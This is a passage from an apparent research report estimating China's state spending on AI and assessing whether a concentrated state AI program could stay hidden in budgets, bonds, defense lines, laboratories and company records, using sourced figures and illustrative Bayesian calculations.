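The 14 billion yuan figure is an upper limit only if the category labels are right, since even a small part of "other" or park infrastructure would exceed it. The amount that goes to debt hardly matters by comparison. The only limit that would hold regardless of the labels is the whole 3 trillion yuan, which is too high to be useful.

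Checking the labels would be a lot of work because special bonds supported more than 48,000 projects in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance. A researcher could instead read a random sample of a few hundred implementation plans from the two large categories, which would narrow the range far more than better national totals would.

The calculation also covers only bond money. In Xuchang, bonds paid for 63 percent of the project, and at that ratio 14 billion yuan of bonds would support about 22 billion yuan of investment. The total could reach 70 billion yuan if the bonds served as project capital and covered only a fifth of the cost, but this is unlikely because local governments used only a little over 300 billion yuan of all their special bonds this way in 2025.

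### Which data researchers can still get

Some of the older studies would be hard to repeat, because their data has stopped, thinned out or become harder to reach from abroad.

| Source | What researchers have lost | What is still available |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, a commercial database | Access for most foreign analysts, since May 2023 | Listed companies' own reports |
| Land sale prices | Wind's series on below-market sales after 2017, and an older data set that the IMF had used | Land registry data, which the IMF's researchers used in 2025 |
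| Military budget | Detailed figures for equipment after 2017 | The yearly total |
| Military procurement notices | Details of classified contracts | CSET's published data on contracts from 2020 |
| National research programs | Acharya and Arnold could get funding calls for only part of 2018 and 2019 | The ministry's totals for each type of research |
| Company registration records | Ownership is hard to follow through several layers of funds | Specialist firms can still trace many shareholders |

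After the land data were lost, DiPippo and colleagues had no figures for 2018 or 2019, so in *Red Ink* they used the average of the three previous years. Their estimate for cheap land in 2019 is therefore not based on any land sales from that year.

Military procurement may be the hardest of these subjects to bring up to date. Researchers can check CSET's findings for 2020 against its published data, but that data predates the current generation of AI models. The 1.9 percent share could be several times higher now, but researchers can't determine that from the old contracts.

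Company ownership is better documented. In August 2026, WireScreen (2026), a company that maps Chinese corporate ownership, listed the shareholders of several leading AI developers, including government bodies that held their stakes through layers of other companies.

The best remaining sources are documents required to raise money, such as listed companies' accounts and the project papers for special bonds. Relying on them introduces a bias, because researchers see far more of the investment funded through stock exchanges and public bond sales than of the investment funded by banks.

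### Is the state's share larger than it looks?

Rhodium's survey suggests that companies, most of them private, pay for most of China's AI investment. The three state telecom operators' computing plans make up only about 8 percent of the survey's total. However, some evidence suggests that the state's actual share is much larger.

Banks that are at least half state-owned hold about 60 percent of China's banking assets, according to DiPippo and colleagues, and under a broader definition nearly all the major banks are state-owned. When Alibaba or Tencent borrows in China, the lender is therefore likely to be a state bank.

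The state is also the main investor in Chinese private equity and venture capital funds. Government-led funds supplied 41 percent of their capital in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2020, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. Adding state-owned companies brings the share to 78 percent. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reports that new capital still comes mainly from state-backed investors, and that the third phase of the national chip fund had been invited to join a financing round for DeepSeek, a leading AI developer.

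Some of this state money is hard to identify from a company's list of direct shareholders. WireScreen traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot AI's Beijing company to 18 government bodies. Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models.

But the 78 percent figure covers all kinds of investment funds, and large companies that don't depend on such funds account for most of the spending in Rhodium's AI survey. Private shareholders are also prominent in the newer developers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent of its Beijing company. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups known as China's "AI tigers", and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder in MiniMax.

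This table gives a rough range for the state's yearly spending, using the estimates above and the earlier figures for financing vehicles:

| Channel | Low, billion yuan | High, billion yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators' computing | 75 | 75 | Plans for 2026 |
| Public AI research | 20 | 83 | AI's share in 2018, applied to 2025 spending |
| Special bonds for AI computing | 0.3 | 103 | Lowest and highest results above |
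| Financing vehicles | Near 0 | 212 | Up to 5 percent of net investment |
| Government funds' AI investments | 14 | 141 | $2 billion to about $20 billion a year |
| Total | About 109 | About 614 | |

Without the telecom operators, Rhodium's total is 857 billion yuan. The state's share of the combined spending would therefore be about 11 percent in the low case and 42 percent in the high case.

The high case is probably much too high. It counts some money twice, since a financing vehicle may build a computing center with special bonds, and an AI developer may use a government fund's investment to rent computers from a company in Rhodium's survey. It also includes 141 billion yuan a year from government funds, which is more than all investors put into information technology in 2024, according to the Tsinghua figures. No published evidence supports the 5 percent figure for financing vehicles.

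The state's share could therefore be several times the 8 percent that Rhodium's survey initially suggests, but it remains below half even under generous assumptions. The range excludes AI projects funded by the central government's ultra-long bonds and purchases by unlisted state groups, because there are no usable figures for either.

Counting bank loans as state money can change the estimate more than any of these channels. Suppose private companies borrow 200 billion yuan from state banks for AI in 2026. Including those loans would raise the low estimate from 11 to 32 percent. The state would then be a major source of finance, but the companies would have to repay the loans, and if they paid interest half a percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy would be only 1 billion yuan a year.

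Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* also describes the Chinese state as an important but not dominant source of AI funding. Recorded Future judged in early 2025 that government-led AI funding in China was probably greater than that of US federal and state governments, while private investment in AI companies was far larger in the United States. The Chinese state's share looks large partly because private investment there is comparatively small. Rhodium estimates that China's whole AI buildout is 15 to 20 percent as large as America's.

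If Beijing carried out the reported 2 trillion yuan data center plan, an extra 400 billion yuan a year of state spending would raise even the low estimate of the state's share from 11 to about 37 percent. Rhodium expects any more aggressive state investment to go mainly to chips rather than to the leading AI developers, so it could add a lot to China's computing supply without giving the state much larger stakes in those developers.

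## Where a concentrated AI program could escape notice

A concentrated AI program is a single state-directed effort to build the most advanced AI, with its own budget, staff and computing power. No such program appears by name in the budgets, bond documents or company accounts described so far. Whether these records would reveal one depends mainly on its size and how many organizations share the cost.

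### The size test

This table compares a hypothetical program costing 100 billion yuan a year (about $14.5 billion), and programs of 20 and 300 billion yuan, with the sources that could fund them. The budget figures come from the Ministry of Finance, except the 2026 defense budget, which comes from *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%* (Zhao, 2026).

| Possible source of money | Its size, billion yuan | 20 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
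|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central state capital operations, 2025 | 130 | 15% | 77% | 231% |
| Three telecom operators' capital spending, 2026 plans | About 260 | 8% | 39% | 116% |
| Central science and technology, 2026 | 426 | 5% | 23% | 70% |
| Defense, 2026 | 1,910 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Financing vehicles' net investment, 2025 | 4,250 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| New special-purpose bonds, 2026 quota | 4,400 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 7% |
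| Government-managed funds, 2025 | 11,287 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A new 100 billion yuan program would be obvious in the central science budget. That budget is due to grow by only 39 billion yuan in 2026, so the program would use up all the growth and take another 61 billion from existing research. It would also be hard to miss in the state capital account or in the telecom operators' plans.

A concentrated AI program would be much harder to see in the government-managed funds, because the account is so large and its spending can differ widely from the budget. In 2025, spending from these funds was about 1.2 trillion yuan below budget, mostly for reasons such as weak land sales. A 300 billion yuan program would be only a quarter of that gap. Central science spending, by comparison, came within about 10 billion yuan of its budget.

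A 20 billion yuan program could fit almost anywhere. It would take about half of the science budget's planned growth for 2026, a large share, but an increase for "applied research" could explain it. Only the defense budget and the large local accounts could absorb a 300 billion yuan program without a drastic change, and it would be more than twice the 125 billion yuan increase planned for defense.

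All this assumes that the program is new. If it began small in 2020 and grew by a few billion yuan a year, each year's baseline would already include it, and an analyst looking for sudden jumps would miss it.

### Items withheld as state secrets

The National People's Congress' *Budget Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) requires finance departments to publish a budget within 20 days of the legislature approving it, and other departments to publish their own budgets within 20 days of the finance department approving them. All of them must also publish information about their purchases. Article 14 exempts state secrets from all of these requirements. The exemption for purchases may matter most for an AI program, because tender notices are among the few public documents that list chips by type.

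The exemption applies only to publication. Article 4 requires governments to include all their revenue and spending in the budget, and Article 13 forbids spending that the approved budget doesn't list. A secret program that followed the law would therefore still be part of the government's total.

An analyst could look for the one remaining trace by subtracting the science budgets that central departments publish from the central total. Suppose the published budgets for 2026 add up to 300 billion yuan. The central total is 426 billion, so 126 billion would be unexplained. That gap would be an upper limit on secret research in the science line, but probably far above the actual amount, because it would also include ordinary money that the ministry had not yet assigned to a department.

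Officials face weak limits on what they can classify. The 2014 rules on state secrets, in a translation by Human Rights in China (2014), forbid an agency to classify anything the law requires it to disclose. But the Budget Law requires disclosure only of what isn't secret, so the rule is circular for budgets. An agency that classifies an AI cluster on security grounds no longer has to publish the cluster's cost.

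Agencies sometimes disclose that they have left secret projects out of their budgets, as Shenzhen's science bureau did in its 2026 budget. Such a disclosure doesn't reveal how large the projects are or whether they have anything to do with AI.

### Central spending that the yearly report does not name

The finance ministry's yearly report lists seven items of central government spending: diplomacy, defense, public security, education, science and technology, stockpiles, and interest on debt. In 2025 these made up 3,586 billion yuan of the 4,303 billion total. The remaining 717 billion is seven times the cost of the hypothetical program, so it looks like a good place to hide the program.

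Most of the central spending outside those seven items is mundane. The ministry's much longer table for 2022, *2022年中央本级支出预算表* (2022), divides all of that spending among 16 headings, which total 638 billion yuan.

| Heading in the 2022 budget | Billion yuan | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| General public services | 150.8 | Tax offices, 85.0 |
| Other spending | 80.3 | No breakdown |
| Social security and employment | 80.0 | Pensions for public employees, 67.1 |
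| Housing | 61.8 | Help with home purchases for public employees, 33.4 |
| Transport | 48.7 | Railways, 37.2 |
| Disaster prevention | 41.9 | Fire services, 33.7 |
| Finance | 39.2 | "Financial development", 32.8, with no breakdown |
| Industry and information | 29.6 | Manufacturing, 25.3, mostly without a breakdown |
| Eight smaller headings | 105.8 | Weather services, farming, hospitals and others |

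The large amounts without a breakdown are "other spending", "financial development" and about 19 billion yuan of the manufacturing money. These total 132 billion yuan, a fifth of the 638 billion. If the share was the same in 2025, about 150 billion of that year's 717 billion yuan would have no breakdown, and a 100 billion yuan program hidden there would have to take up two-thirds of it.

The strangest heading is "Other spending", under which the ministry spent 25.1 billion yuan in 2021 and budgeted 80.3 billion for 2022. The increase could have paid for two programs of 20 billion yuan each. But the ministry may simply put money there at the start of the year and move it to other headings once it has decided who will spend it.

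The science line has bigger gaps than the unnamed spending. The Ministry of Finance's *2023 Central Government Expenditure Budget Table* (2023) gives a total of 328.0 billion yuan for science and technology. Applied research receives 149.3 billion of this, with no breakdown. The table's eight sections add up to only 252.9 billion, which leaves 75.1 billion outside any section. An outsider therefore can't tell what 68 percent of the money is for, beyond "science and technology" or "applied research".

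As with the unassigned money in the 2018 accounts, much of the missing 75 billion yuan probably belongs to the sections for major projects and "other" science spending, which the table omits. A smaller gap, in basic research, is more relevant to AI. The basic research items in the 2023 table add up to 6.3 billion yuan less than their stated total, and the table has no entry for "laboratories and related facilities", which is on the code list. Some or all of the 6.3 billion could be for national laboratories.

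Tracking these gaps from year to year can still be useful. The money not assigned to any section was about 79 billion yuan in both 2021 and 2022, and 75 billion in the 2023 budget. Spending on applied research was also flat, at 144 to 153 billion yuan. The central science line therefore shows no sign that a new program costing tens of billions of yuan began in those years, though officials could have made room for one by cutting other research.

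The 2022 budget also allowed central departments to spend 70 billion yuan left over from earlier years, and the table doesn't divide this money by purpose. The figures for past spending subtract money that the ministry took back, so a low figure doesn't prove that little was spent. In 2021, these subtractions brought reported central spending on technology research and development to minus 1.3 billion yuan.

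More AI spending may go unnoticed under the industry heading in local budgets than in the central budget. Local governments pay for most industrial support. *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026), an analysis by the German research institute MERICS, found that national spending on resource extraction and industry rose 78 percent from 2019 to 2024, while science spending rose only 27 percent from 2019 to 2025. The ministry had not released a 2025 figure for industry spending when MERICS published the analysis. The increase could include subsidies for chip plants and computing centers, but also for batteries, cars or mines.

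### The defense budget

The 2023 table lists 1 million yuan for noise pollution but shows the whole defense budget, 1.55 trillion yuan, on a single line.

Defense is the largest central account that the budget tables don't break down, so a 100 billion yuan AI program could not be distinguished from spending on ships or salaries. It would still have to compete with them for money. Defense spending in 2025 matched its budget almost exactly, and a new program of that size would take four-fifths of the increase planned for 2026, when the armed forces presumably also want higher pay and new weapons. A 20 billion yuan program would take only a sixth.

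Outside estimates of military spending wouldn't expose the program either. Grevatt and MacDonald (2023), writing for the defense publisher Janes, put China's total for 2023 at about $269 billion, compared with the $225 billion it announced. They added soldiers' pensions and part of national research spending. The $44 billion difference is three times the cost of the hypothetical program, and it depends on judgments about which civilian spending counts as military.

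The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also starts from official documents. Its *National Budget Archive* includes the ministry's tables for defense, the armed police, and science and technology. If officials recorded an AI program under any of these headings, an estimate based on the tables could include the money without revealing the program.

Military AI research could also be funded through the civilian science line, as the Janes method assumes some military research is. An analyst could miss it by searching only the defense budget or by assuming that all science spending is civilian.

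The remaining traces of a concentrated AI program are mostly outside the budget. The military publishes some procurement notices and classifies others. A program to build leading AI models would also need civilian researchers, many of whom have published papers and have colleagues who would notice if they stopped publishing.

### Defense and electronics groups

A state-owned defense or electronics group, such as China Electronics Technology Group, could run the program through one of its unlisted research institutes. This would keep the staff and machines in an organization that already handles secret work.

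The group would still need the money. It could receive military contracts, which would put the cost in the defense line, or new capital from the state, though 100 billion yuan would be easy to notice in the state capital account. It could also borrow. 100 billion yuan is nearly three-quarters of the entire 2026 capital spending plan of China Mobile, which has a very large income from phone customers.

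If the group sells bonds to the public, its published accounts would show a jump in debt and equipment, but probably not what the equipment was. If state banks made all the loans privately, outsiders might see nothing until the banks or the group disclosed their largest exposures. A 20 billion yuan program would be much easier to fund from several years of ordinary contracts.

### Two laboratories in Shanghai

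National laboratories can receive money from central and local governments at the same time. Shanghai's table of planned bond spending for 2026 lists 500 million yuan for the premises of Pujiang Laboratory, also known as Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 350 million yuan for a Lingang Laboratory campus. The city's science commission supervises both projects.

Pujiang Laboratory develops large AI models, while Lingang Laboratory does biomedical research, including the search for new drugs. Counting both as AI laboratories would overstate the AI laboratory funding in the table by 70 percent.

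The two projects make up only about 7 percent of the 12.5 billion yuan of general bonds in the table. Pujiang Laboratory's premises have 920 million yuan of bond money, including the 420 million that Shanghai used for them in 2024. That is less than 1 percent of the hypothetical program. The bonds are for buildings, so the money for researchers' pay would come from elsewhere, as would probably the money for AI chips. The science commission's own budget, in which the main projects are unnamed, might cover some of these costs, and central grants might cover more.

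Other entries in the same table are harder to explain. Three "industrialization projects" called Xin Jinwan, Xin Donghai and Xin Pujiang have 4.44 billion yuan of special-purpose bonds planned for 2026, more than twice their 2025 amount. Another 1.5 billion yuan is for land in Dongfang Xingang, a chip industry park, for something called the "S project". The next two entries are for land in the same park for a company the table names, SJ Semiconductor, and total 124 million yuan, about a twelfth of the amount for the S project's land.

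Shanghai may be keeping a company's plans confidential until the company signs a contract, which is common when cities compete for factories. The S project may not involve AI. But the entry illustrates how a public table can list a large technology project under the ordinary label "land reserve" and give its size without identifying its owner.

A national laboratory would still leave traces, including building tenders, job notices, research papers and sometimes a published budget. Even the National Time Service Center, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that keeps the country's standard time, publishes one. A well-known AI laboratory can't hide its existence or its chip purchases, but it could more easily hide what the chips are for, because it has an obvious public reason to own them.

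### City investment funds and the Shenzhen chip network

City investment funds could supply part of the money by buying shares in the companies that run the program. Local governments disclosed 82.5 billion yuan of bonds for such funds in 2025, which would not cover a program spending 100 billion yuan a year. A program spending 20 billion yuan a year would need about a quarter of that amount, which several cities could supply together. The main trace of the spending would then be in the company register.

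Two reports on China's chip industry show how well this kind of arrangement can work. City-backed investors in Shenzhen have funded a network of chip firms tied to Huawei. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a secret project in the same city.

Scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to China. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the technology and finished the prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

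The secrecy was elaborate. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated companies and state research institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers. It kept its own teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Intermediary companies sometimes bought parts to hide the final buyer from the seller.

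Reuters reports that the government runs the project but doesn't identify who paid for it. The city-backed investors may have funded some of its suppliers, but owning shares in Huawei-linked companies doesn't mean they funded the laboratory. The money could also have come from central research funds, Huawei's own income or the defense budget.

Outsiders had some clues before December 2025:

- A team led by ASML's former head of light source technology, at a Shanghai institute, filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.
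- An optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025.
- Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020.
- Sellers were auctioning old ASML equipment on a public Chinese website.

These clues showed that China was working hard on lithography, which was already publicly known, but not that a prototype existed. In April 2025, after the team had finished the prototype, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine. Reuters learned about the prototype from people with knowledge of the project, and its account doesn't draw on budget documents.

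A later discovery depended more on company records. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the company leading production of a less advanced kind of lithography machine. Two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, had set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. The company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations.

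Company and recruitment records show that Aishengna has the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker. Potkin's source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai's older state-backed lithography company.

Aishengna's owners, capital and address were therefore on record, but the press didn't identify the company's role for almost three years, and then only with the help of an inside source who explained what the records meant. Registered capital is only what shareholders have committed to pay, so the 7 billion yuan doesn't show how much Aishengna has spent.

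Both cases support the view that China can keep a state technology project quiet for years. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same with a 100 billion yuan AI program, because the lithography projects were probably much cheaper. If the EUV effort employed 3,000 engineers at 500,000 yuan a year each, their pay would be 1.5 billion yuan. Even with several times that amount added for parts and laboratories, the yearly cost would be below that of the smallest program in the size test. Lithography research also depends mainly on scarce experts, while a leading AI program needs a huge amount of hardware.

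### Sites, chips, power and people

To estimate roughly how much hardware the program could buy, suppose it spends half its yearly budget on AI chips at 150,000 yuan each, the price assumed earlier for China Mobile. Suppose also that each chip needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

| Yearly cost of program | Chips bought in a year | Power for those chips | Equivalent in Xuchang computing centers |
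|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion yuan | 67,000 | 67 megawatts | 14 |
| 100 billion yuan | 333,000 | 333 megawatts | 69 |
| 300 billion yuan | 1 million | 1,000 megawatts | 208 |

A site with 67 megawatts of computing would not be unusual in a country with more than 24,000 megawatts of data centers. A site of 1,000 megawatts would need large power lines, substations and cooling equipment, which satellite images can show. It would also take a million chips a year from a market where companies already struggle to get enough. Chip makers, their suppliers and competing buyers such as Alibaba would have reason to ask where the chips had gone.

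Hiring would also leave a trace, because the most capable AI researchers are few and know one another. The Shenzhen project favored recently retired people, whose absence from a company would attract less attention. Recruiters for an AI program would want mid-career researchers, so they would find that method harder to copy.

If the program borrowed, its lenders would ask for documents, and some of these would be public if the money came from special-purpose bonds or publicly issued company bonds. But a program with Beijing's support could instead borrow privately from a state bank, which would keep its credit file confidential.

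The best counterargument to all these traces is that the state could divide the program. Here is one way to divide 100 billion yuan a year:

| Source | Amount, billion yuan | Share of that source |
|---|---|---|
| Defense budget | 30 | 1.6% of the 2026 budget |
| Ultra-long treasury bonds for major projects | 20 | 2.5% of the 2026 amount |
| Central science budget | 15 | 3.5% of the 2026 budget |
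| Telecom operators | 15 | 6% of planned capital spending |
| Special bonds labeled as park infrastructure | 10 | About 1% of likely 2026 spending |
| Government investment funds | 10 | 7% of the high estimate of their AI investment |

No source changes by more than 7 percent. Each owner could also give its part an innocent description, such as a cloud center, an industrial park or an equipment upgrade, and nobody would need to falsify an account. An analyst with full access to any one of these sources would see a medium-sized project and have no particular reason to connect it to the others.

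Dividing the money among six sources, however, means that six sets of officials, auditors and contractors each know something about the program. The machines are also much harder to divide than the money, because developers train the largest models on many chips with very fast connections between them. The program would therefore be better off with a few big sites, even if they had dozens of legal owners, and satellites could photograph those sites regardless of who owned them.

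Splitting up a program hides it well from someone reading budgets, but less well from someone counting chips or substations. A program inside an ordinary commercial data center would be the hardest for either of them to detect. If China Mobile or Alibaba rented a third of a large site to a state laboratory, the building, the chips and the power would all be public knowledge, and only the customer would be secret.

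### What a missing budget line proves

The absence of a budget line for a national AI program is weak evidence that no program exists. Even if China had such a program, its budgets would almost certainly not contain a line for it, because the official code list has no entry for AI and the law allows officials to withhold secrets.

Single-line budgets, coded project names and unlisted companies are little evidence of a hidden AI program, because the accounts would look much the same without one. Chinese public finance was just as opaque when the money was going to roads and sewers, and defense was a single line in the budget long before large AI models existed.

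Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference between weak and strong evidence clearer. Let *P* be the probability of a program before the search, *a* the chance of a given finding if the program exists, and *b* the chance of the same finding if it doesn't. The probability afterward is:

**P × a ÷ (P × a + (1 − P) × b)**

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that China has a concentrated program. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

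| Finding | Chance if a program exists | Chance if none exists | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget line for the program | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |
| Opaque accounts | 100% | 95% | 10.5% |
| A search of sites, chips, power and hiring finds nothing, 20 billion yuan program | 70% | 90% | 8% |
| The same search, 100 billion yuan program | 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| The same search, 300 billion yuan program | 5% | 90% | 0.6% |

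The 90 percent figure allows for false alarms, since a search would sometimes mistake a commercial data center for a secret one. The budget findings barely change the probability in either direction. A physical search that finds nothing is much more informative, but only about large programs. An analyst could then be fairly confident that China had no 300 billion yuan program, but would have learned little about whether it had a 20 billion yuan one.

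The result also depends on how good the search was. If nobody had checked the largest data centers' customers, for example, the 30 percent estimate for the chance of missing a 100 billion yuan program would be much too low. An analyst who reports finding no program should therefore say what size of program the search could have found and how likely it was to find one.
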